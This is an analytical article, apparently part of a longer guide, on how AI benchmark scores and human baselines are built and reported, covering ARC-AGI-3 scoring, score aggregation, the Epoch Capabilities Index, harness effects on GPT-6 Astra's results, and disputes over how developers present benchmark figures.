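| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public, ten per game | Performance of a first-time player |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online, average age about 39 | Median score |
| Baby Vision | 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree | Average accuracy, 92.3% on the two kinds of question used |

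"Human performance" therefore has three meanings in one paper. Testing sixteen graduates can show that the Baby Vision questions are answerable, but not how well people in general would do.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what testers should disclose about a human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how the human test differed from the model's. Under the standard, testers without a human baseline should explain why they have none. Readers can use the same list to assess any claim that a model has reached human level.

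### ARC Prize's human study

ARC Prize held its sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco and did not mention AI testing to the participants. Each person saw a game once, with no instructions, and had to stop after 30 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people, working independently, finished every level. Otherwise it sent the game back to its developer for changes.

Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, according to ARC Prize's post on Astra. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a base payment of about $130 and a total of 458 participants. These differences are too small to affect the baseline much.

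The way ARC Prize paid people may matter more. Participants tried about nine games per session, so someone who was stuck could reasonably give up and try to earn $5 from the next game. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far below the limit, so some people probably gave up on games they could have finished. The bonus also rewarded finishing a game regardless of how many actions it took, although the benchmark scores models on how many actions they use. People who were paid to use fewer actions might have set a harder baseline.

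The study meets some of Burnell and colleagues' conditions. People and models received the same prompt and the same list of available actions. The participants varied in age, education, income and occupation, but ARC Prize did not try to match the wider population, and everyone had to attend in San Francisco. People had a time limit, whereas ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This lowers a model's score very little, because finishing the level at that point would earn only 4% of the credit.

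### From action counts to a score

The baseline for a level is the median action count among the people who completed it, or the slower of the two middle players if their number is even. With h as the baseline and a as the number of actions the model took:

level score = (h / a)²

Suppose four people complete a level in 20, 30, 40 and 90 actions. The baseline is 40. A model that takes 50 actions scores (40/50)², or 64%, and one that takes 80 actions scores 25%.

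The game score is a weighted average in which each level's weight is its number. For a game with n levels:

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

If a model scores 100%, 64%, 25% and 25% on the first four levels of a five-level game and fails the last, its game score is 4.03/15, or about 27%. A simple average would give 43%, but the game score gives less weight to the early levels, which a player can sometimes pass by luck.

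The first of two caps limits a model that beats the baseline to 115% for a level, so that one clever shortcut doesn't distort the result. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* would allow 132%, because it caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%. The second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes four levels out of five can't score more than 10/15, or 67%.

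ARC Prize changed these rules after previewing the benchmark. The baseline was originally the second-best player's action count, which is 30 in the example above, so the model that took 50 actions would have scored 36%. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make that baseline impossible to match, however well the player did afterwards. ARC Prize also raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would lower the overall score less. It says the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

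The higher cap makes a perfect score slightly less demanding, because a model can make up for a weak level by beating the baseline on another. ARC Prize says that a model scoring 100% has at least matched the baseline on every level, but a model could take twice the baseline number of actions on the first level of a five-level game, match the baseline on the next three, and earn 115% on the last. Its weighted total would be 0.25 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5.75, or 15 out of 15.

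### When only the finishers count

The baseline leaves out people who gave up, so it describes a typical successful player. Suppose that ten people had tried the level in the example with four finishers. A model that took 40 actions would have done better than seven of them (the slowest finisher and the six who failed), but by ARC Prize's measure it would only have matched the human baseline.

ARC Prize released records of 342 plays of its 25 public games, which are easier than its non-public ones. People finished every level in only 145 of the plays, or 42%. In the game ka59, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 got stuck on the second level. Three of the ten people who played it finished all seven levels, but two finished only the first and three finished none, so five got no further than Opus. Finishing one level of seven limits the game score to 1/28, or less than 4%. That score looks far below human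 level, although half the people tested did no better.

The last levels have the fewest finishers and carry the most weight. Twelve people played the public game sp80, and two finished it. The slower of the two set the baseline for the last level, which counts for 6/21, or 29%, of the game score.

A critic who posts as momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the analysis to produce the result. The criticism of the contrast is fair, because "100%" means that at least two people solved each game. No single person solved all of them, whereas each AI score comes from one system that attempted them all. The rule for including a game is also lenient, since even if only one person in ten could solve a game, a panel of ten would include at least two solvers about 26% of the time.

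The accusation of p-hacking goes too far, though, because ARC Prize states its rules and has published the solve counts for the public games. The demanding baseline made the gap between models and people look larger in March 2026, when models scored below 1%, but it also makes Astra's later success more impressive, because Astra was compared with people who had solved the levels.

### Percentiles and their margins

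A percentile counts the people who failed as well. For each of their ten mental faculties, Burnell and colleagues would calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. Suppose 200 people take a set of memory tasks and a system scores higher than 170 of them. It stands at the 85th percentile of that sample. A different 200 people would give a slightly different result, and the usual 95% margin is:

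1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.049

With a sample of 200 people, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a system at the 85th percentile of the sample is probably between the 80th and 90th percentiles of people in general. Halving the margin would take four times as many people. With only 50 people, the margin would be about 10 points. Very high percentiles also need large samples because so few people score in that range. The top 1% of 200 people is two people.

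This margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled. Burnell and colleagues name three further sources of uncertainty: the quality of the tasks, whether they measure the intended ability, and the randomness of the system's own answers. A larger sample of people fixes none of these. It doesn't fix a biased sample either, so if all 200 people are students, the result is a precise comparison only with students.

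Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but beating the median on all ten is harder than matching an average person, because most people score below the median on at least one.

Chance makes the standard even harder to meet. Suppose a system's true place is the 55th percentile on all ten faculties, and a separate group of 200 people takes the tasks for each faculty. The system would appear above the median on any one faculty about 92% of the time, but on all ten only about 45% of the time. A score slightly below the median on one faculty may reflect a real weakness or an unlucky sample, so each percentile needs to be reported with its margin of error.

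### Three ways to combine the scores

Many readers want one score instead of ten. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by how many there are. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product. The minimum is the lowest score. The table applies all three to invented systems.

| Scores on ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
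| Nine of 90 and one of 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine of 90 and one of 1 | 81.1 | 57.4 | 1 |
| Nine of 90 and one of 30 | 84 | 80.6 | 30 |
| Ten of 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The system in the first row scores 11 points higher than the steady one in the last row by the arithmetic mean, but 70 points lower by the geometric mean. Which one ranks higher therefore depends entirely on whether strength in nine abilities can make up for having none of the tenth.

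With the geometric mean, raising the weakest score from 0 to 1 adds 57 points to the total, while raising it from 1 to 30 adds only 23. Tests are rarely precise enough to distinguish a score of 0 from a score of 1, so a lucky guess can greatly increase the total. Taking the minimum score as the total avoids that jump but doesn't count progress on anything except the weakest ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. The choice of rule matters for scores below 100%, including the one behind the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI. It makes no difference at 100%, their threshold for AGI, because a system with full marks in every domain scores 100% under all three rules.

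### The coherence-based measure

Soon after Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores, Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that an arithmetic mean lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. The proposed replacement uses a whole family of averages. Write each domain score s as a fraction between 0 and 1, and choose a number p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

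When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down more. The formula doesn't work at exactly 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which Fourati uses there. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati doesn't pick one value of p. The coherence-based score is the average of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1:

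coherence-based score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's 58% comes from the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores should be zero, because it scored zero for storing new memories. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth to keep the calculation stable, which gives GPT-5 16%. Using one thousandth instead would give about 31%, and one billionth about 8%. The coherence-based score is much less sensitive to this choice, and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

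The argument for penalising unevenness is that mental abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason and long-term memory to build on what they learn. In engineering, too, the weakest part of a complex system can limit the whole. Fourati simulates a version of GPT-5 whose score for storing memories rises from 0% to 30%. This would raise the arithmetic mean by only three percentage points, but the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. If the lack of memory really does hold back every other ability, the geometric mean reflects the improvement more accurately.

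A deaf person who scored zero for hearing would have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would conclude that they had no general intelligence. Some abilities can compensate for others, yet the geometric mean treats all ten as equally essential. A zero can also reflect how a developer built a product, as GPT-4's zero for hearing did.

The result also depends on how the tester groups the abilities, because each domain score is an average of narrower ones. When Fourati also applies the geometric mean within the domains, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19% and its hearing score falls from 60% almost to zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound. A sceptic could answer that almost any system, or person, will score near zero if the tester divides abilities finely enough.

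Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% at high reasoning effort. This is weak evidence because percentages on different scales can be close by coincidence. The match has also probably not lasted. By July 2026 the GPT-5.6 series scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. A system with perfect marks in nine domains and zero for storing memories would get only about 38% on Fourati's measure, so the two figures must now be far apart unless the newer models had gained that kind of memory.

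Fourati recommends publishing the arithmetic mean, which shows breadth, alongside the coherence-based score, which shows balance. This is sensible, though a reader who has the ten separate scores needs neither. The lowest of the ten is usually the most useful number for judging a claim that AGI has arrived, because a claim of general ability has to hold for the weakest ability too.

### Putting different tests on one scale

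All these averages depend on every system having taken the same tests. But developers stop running saturated tests on new models, and old models never took the new tests. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can compare students who sat different exams. It uses one set of results to estimate both how able each student is and how difficult each question is. A student gets more credit for doing well on an exam that able students find hard.

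Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI value. D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

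| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well but saturates quickly. The shallow one remains informative over a much wider range.

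The computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model's score a 90% interval. These intervals are often wider than the differences people argue about. In a table Epoch AI compiled before Astra's release, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8), and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). The two intervals mostly overlap, so the table gives little reason to call either model better.

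Testing agencies normally apply item response theory to individual questions, but the ECI applies it to each benchmark's overall score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, explains that results for single questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, and that the index was meant to cover a wide variety of tests. As a result, the way questions are grouped into benchmarks affects the index. MMLU, a knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, counts as one benchmark. If its makers split it into two similar halves, it would have roughly twice the influence, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

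### Why the index has no AGI threshold

Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the estimated gap between those two models. In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167. Its 17-point lead over GPT-5 is 85% of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a benchmark like WeirdML in the table above, the formula predicts a score of about 59% for GPT-5 and about 85% for Astra.

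Only differences between scores are meaningful on this scale, because its zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. Astra's score of 167 is 11% higher than GPT-5's 150, but that does not make Astra 11% more intelligent. Epoch AI calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves". It says that a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the task length METR measures. That relationship was based on the data available at the time and may not hold for later models.

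The index has no maximum, and its calculation includes no human results, so no value on it represents human level. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, not for a set that covers a list of mental abilities. A model with no long-term memory could therefore keep rising on the index as long as few of the benchmarks required it. The values can also shift when Epoch AI adds new results, and it may revisit the two reference models. If someone set the threshold for AGI at 170, a model might cross it without having changed.

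Giving people the same benchmarks would place them on the same scale as models, but their position would be hard to interpret. The formula gives each test-taker a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty, so it assumes that people and models find the same tests hard. ARC Prize designed its puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI, while many people would fail the graduate science questions that leading models now answer almost perfectly. A person could score well above a model on the puzzles and well below it on the science questions, and no single position on the scale would describe both results.

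## Running the test: the model, its software and its settings

The tester has to choose a harness (the software around the model) and a reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games with two harnesses and six effort settings. The twelve scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, and all of them are correct, because each measures Astra's performance under a different combination of harness and effort.

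### What the model keeps between moves

A game in ARC-AGI-3 can take hundreds of moves. Before each move, the model works out what to do in reasoning that the customer doesn't see.

The Standard harness discards that reasoning after every move, though the model can still see recent moves and any notes it carried forward. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that this harness also deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell about 42 grids would reach that limit. ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra made at frame 708 of one game. If the same limit still applied, the harness had by then deleted most of the game from the conversation, leaving Astra only its notes on the deleted part.

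Astra wrote good notes. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn number, the player's position, whether the player was carrying anything and which way it faced.

The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of an overlong conversation with a summary. A theory the model forms on move 10 can therefore still guide it on move 300. The disadvantage is that outsiders can read the notes but not the preserved reasoning.

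### Astra's twelve scores

ARC Prize published the score and cost of every run on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
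| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Reasoning effort changes Astra's score a lot on the Standard harness but very little on the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter than in its best Standard result. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average of several, so the differences between the adapter scores are too small to show that Astra plays better at high effort than at max.

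Two results at the "none" setting are odd. On the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. One guess is that Astra did more of its working in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. Chance may also have played a part. The adapter also raised the score at "none" from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though a model with its reasoning turned off should have little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses probably accounts for most of that gain.

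The action-efficiency result also needs to be reported with its test settings. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, with the Provider Adapter at max effort. That run scored 98.6%; the 99.9% score came from a different run. Astra can't have done as well on the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7%, because a model that beat the baseline on 96% of levels would score far higher. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, citing the 96% figure without naming the harness or the effort level.

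### What the runs cost

The adapter was cheaper at every setting. Astra solved 167 pairings of a game and an effort setting with both harnesses, and ARC Prize found that the adapter runs in those pairings used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster.

Max effort was the cheapest setting with both harnesses, although it allows the most thinking per move. Low effort cost more and gave a worse result. Max effort was probably cheaper because the model needs fewer moves when it thinks more about each one, and the tester pays for every request.

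The costs are based on OpenAI's retail prices, so they show what a customer would pay, not what OpenAI spends. The 99.9% run averaged about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, roughly a twenty-seventh as much. It also estimates that the electricity a brain uses costs 0.067 cents per game, and calls this the closer proxy. Comparing the run's cost with that estimate is less useful, because a retail price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit.

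All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's published policy allows for a semi-private run. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also says that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000. ARC Prize evidently either made an exception for Astra or had not updated its rules, but it doesn't explain which in its post on the model.

### The July dispute over two settings

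The argument about harnesses began before Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, had scored 7.8% in official testing on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its researchers reviewed Sol's attempts and blamed the harness for discarding reasoning and deleting old messages. They reran the public games through OpenAI's Responses API, its newer interface for programmers, with retained reasoning and compaction turned on.

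Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It now finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%, which is still higher than Sol's score.

The improvement is best reported as 13.3% to 38.3%, because the 7.8% score came from different games. It isn't clear which games are harder. ARC Prize designed the hidden games to be harder than the public ones, but its testing policy now describes the public ones as harder. Sol's two official scores are consistent with the hidden games being harder. OpenAI ran the test that produced the 38.3%, so that score is self-reported.

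The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, in reply, ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every API customer could use. He conceded that letting each company use its own settings created "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

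The Decoder read his reply as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, the test conditions were less equal than claimed. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's two settings meet Chollet's criterion, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex both use them and OpenAI recommends them to all developers. When ARC Prize tested Astra a few weeks later, it reported results with and without such features.

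### Harnesses built by outsiders

An experiment with Duke University shows why Chollet made his distinction. With a hand-written harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. Most of the skill in the first result came from those developers.

Outsiders have since published near-perfect scores with a later model, Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize had verified the model's score at 30.16%, at high effort on the semi-private games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% with the same model and an open-source kit for building AI agents. According to Strands, Nvidia's 100% on the public games also came from Opus 5, with a harness called AVO. Strands apparently used the public games too, since its test had 25 games, the same number as the public set. Both scores are self-reported,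 and neither is directly comparable with the 30.16% on the semi-private games.

The Strands harness saves each grid as text in one file and the history of the game in another. Opus 5 can search the history, write programs to test its ideas, and then save a list of moves for the harness to carry out. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Strands calls this a minimal harness that developers use every day, and its tools for searching and editing files are general. But the published code also includes instructions for the model on how to write ARC-AGI-3's actions. Under Chollet's rule, this knowledge of the benchmark's format makes the harness hard to accept as general-purpose, even though it contains no solutions.

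ARC Prize tested Astra with PRO-LONG, the research harness that Strands based its own on. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its study had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

Some setups let a model start with knowledge of the games. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33% alone and 96.42% with notes from GPT-5.6, which had already played. The second score does not measure how a model copes with an unfamiliar game, though a company might well want its cheaper models to learn from its better ones in this way.

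ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* collects results from outside builders. Entries must be general-purpose and reproducible, but ARC Prize checks scores on ARC-AGI-3 only in extraordinary cases.

### Comparisons that mix conditions

A comparison between two models is fair only if they played the same games with the same harness. Several comparisons people made in 2026 don't meet this condition.

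| Comparison | Same games? | Same harness? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra 99.9% and Sol 7.8% | Yes | No |
| Astra 62.7% and Sol 7.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Sol 38.3% and Opus 5 30.2% | No | No |
| Opus 5 with Strands 99.95% and Opus 5 in official testing 30.16% | No | No |

The first pair of scores spread most widely. In a table on its launch page, OpenAI listed 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol, and only Astra's figure had a footnote about the harness. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued that 7.8% understated Sol's ability because of settings that it later changed for Astra. By that reasoning, the table exaggerated the improvement from Sol to Astra.

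The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed 99.9% against 7.8% without the caveat. It rightly gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison and still calls the jump enormous. The fair gap is 55 points instead of 92, and Astra's score is eight times Sol's. Reporters could have got this right immediately, as Buntz (2026) did on 3 September by leading with the lower figure in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

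A second fair comparison would test both Sol and Astra with the adapter on the semi-private games, but ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't include that score for Sol. Sol's 38.3% on the public games suggests that it would have done considerably better than 7.8%, but doesn't show how much better.

### Whether rivals can use the adapter

TNW describes the Provider Adapter as OpenAI's, and Strands Agents says Anthropic "isn't permitted to use a harness". If both were right, OpenAI would have had an advantage its competitors could not match.

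ARC Prize's testing policy contradicts that. It defines the Provider Adapter as a harness that uses "provider-designed context-management features" and does not limit the condition to OpenAI. The features used in Astra's test are part of OpenAI's API. Any developer can turn them on for an OpenAI model, as TNW acknowledges, but Anthropic or Google would use their own equivalents. Strands may have been thinking of July, when ARC Prize tested Opus 5 under its standard conditions.

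Other companies have since caught up with Astra's scores. The table lists some entries from ARC Prize's *Results* up to 20 November 2026.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 series | 100.00% |

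The list doesn't name the harness used for any of these scores, although ARC Prize promises in its policy to label every result. It gives 99.95% for the GPT-6 series, which is evidently the adapter score, and omits the 62.7%. The other high scores may come from adapters too. If Claude Fable 5.2 earned its 97.72% on the Standard harness, that would be far more impressive than Astra's best result on the same harness. Readers need each model's page as well as the list to rank these systems.

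### Testing the model or the whole system

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize originally argued for a minimal harness so that the benchmark would measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built software around it. ARC Prize also argued that an AGI should not need outside help with a new task. In September, it still expected a future AGI to solve the games on the Standard harness. It values the shared interface as a way to compare companies.

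No harness is neutral. Discarding a model's earlier reasoning is a design decision that disadvantages some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so the Standard harness, which discards it, tests them under conditions they were not trained for and that few users of ChatGPT or Codex would see.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would test the whole system, but as their calculator comparison illustrates, a better harness improves the system and not the model inside it. Their rule of equal access to outside tools means that a tester would give calculators to both people and AI systems or to neither.

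Whether Astra's adapter resembles a calculator is debatable. It let the model keep its earlier thoughts between moves, as ARC Prize's human players could, but gave it no code interpreter and no facts about the games. The adapter therefore seems the fairer condition for comparing Astra with people. PRO-LONG is much more like a calculator, because it let Astra write and run programs, which the human players did not have.

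The Standard harness helps when comparing models because they all run on the same software. Using each company's own adapter would be closer to how customers use the models, but a company could then score higher by improving its software without changing the model.

Results for whole systems also go out of date quickly. OpenAI announced on Astra's launch page that Codex would soon let the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a conversation by default, instead of relying on repeated summaries. After that change, the setup that scored 99.9% no longer matched the one in Codex, even for people using the same model.

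### What every score should state

A published score should come with enough detail for another tester to repeat it:

- the exact model and version
- the set of tasks, and whether it is public
- the harness, including what it keeps between steps and which tools it offers
- the reasoning effort
- the number of runs, and whether the score is an average or the best of several
- the cost, and whether it uses retail prices
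- who ran the test, and when

GPT-6 Astra's best-known result is a score of 99.9% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize published in September 2026. ARC Prize ran the model once at high effort, using the Provider Adapter harness and no code execution, and the run cost $18,817 at retail prices. The score was the highest of six that ARC Prize obtained with that harness at different effort settings.

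## Checking the figures a company publishes

A launch page can list dozens of scores. Most readers can't rerun the tests, but they can ask how the company got each score. Six questions cover most of the problems in the well-known cases.

1. Is the model that took the test the one people can use?
2. Who ran the test?
3. Who paid for the test, and had the developer seen the questions?
4. How many versions, settings or attempts did the company try?
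5. Does the company state the number of tasks, the settings and the margin of error?
6. Has anyone else repeated the result?

A bad answer doesn't make a score false. Usually it means that the score describes something narrower than the headline suggests.

### Whether people can use the tested model

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. ARC Prize tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1, its first set of grid puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the early version scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% without the limit. The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The 88% result was genuine, but customers could not buy the system that achieved it. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers would get less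 computing power. It also said that the early version's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is the best-known case of this kind. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, calculates the scores from these votes. On the usual scale, a model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

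The launch text, which Willison preserved, credited the score to "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. A careful reader could have noticed the phrase, but it doesn't make clear that the public was getting a different version. LMArena said Meta should have explained that the experimental version was customised to please human voters, and then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that they showed Llama 4 giving long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked below several older models.

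Some critics also accused Meta of training on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its work on generative AI, called that "simply not true" and attributed the uneven quality that users saw to hurried installation, according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the model was released, told the Financial Times as he left the company that "Results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he meant that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both men could be right, since a company can avoid training on a test and still choose which model to run on it.

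### Who ran the test

A developer's own result can be far from an outsider's, as happened with o3 on Epoch AI's mathematics test, FrontierMath. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the model could score over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computation per problem. Every other system was below 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 itself and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

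Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test, so it could only suggest reasons for the gap between their results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used more powerful software around the model, allowed more computation, or used different problems. OpenAI's figure could refer to an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. OpenAI also confirmed that the released model was not the one from December.

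The results OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch AI later found, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. But Mark Chen gave only the higher score in his spoken claim. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that he didn't know what the higher scores for o3 and its smaller counterpart meant, and was fairly sure the public couldn't get that performance. Someone deciding whether to use o3 for mathematics should therefore have relied on the 10% figure.

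Developers also test their competitors' models. In a footnote on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that it ran Anthropic's Claude models on a medical test, HealthBench Professional, and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. When Claude Fable 5.1 was blocked from answering, another Claude model answered instead. On two other tests, the scores under Fable's name belong to Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI disclosed all this, but a reader who looks only at the table would assume that every figure in the column came from the same model.

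### Who paid and who had seen the questions

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was still finishing that set when it published the explanation, after the o3 announcement.

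Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December. Even then, Epoch AI did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI admits that its contract allowed it to tell them this, so it was responsible for that part of the failure.

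*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, as saying that OpenAI had a "verbal agreement" not to train on the FrontierMath material. Gary Marcus told a colleague of Meyer's that OpenAI had presented o3 to make it look closer to AGI than it was. He wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems directly, or indirectly by generating similar ones. A member of OpenAI's staff denied that the problems had guided o3's development at all. A commenter on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that a written promise would have been legally riskier to break than a verbal one. Outsiders cannot verify what happened from either kind of promise.

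In November 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the corrected test, still stated that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI's footnotes for Astra's 97.6% on this test don't mention that. The access is a reason for caution but isn't evidence of cheating. Claude Fable 5.1, whose developer had no such access, is listed at 87.8% in the same table, so a model can evidently solve most of the problems without it.

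When a company pays for an outside test of its model, the terms matter more than the payment. The company xAI paid Epoch AI to test its model Grok 4 and supplied free computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement, kept the right to publish whatever it found, and reported that Grok 4 had scored 2% on the hardest problems. Because xAI couldn't suppress this poor result, its payment gives readers little reason to distrust the score.

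### How many versions the company tried

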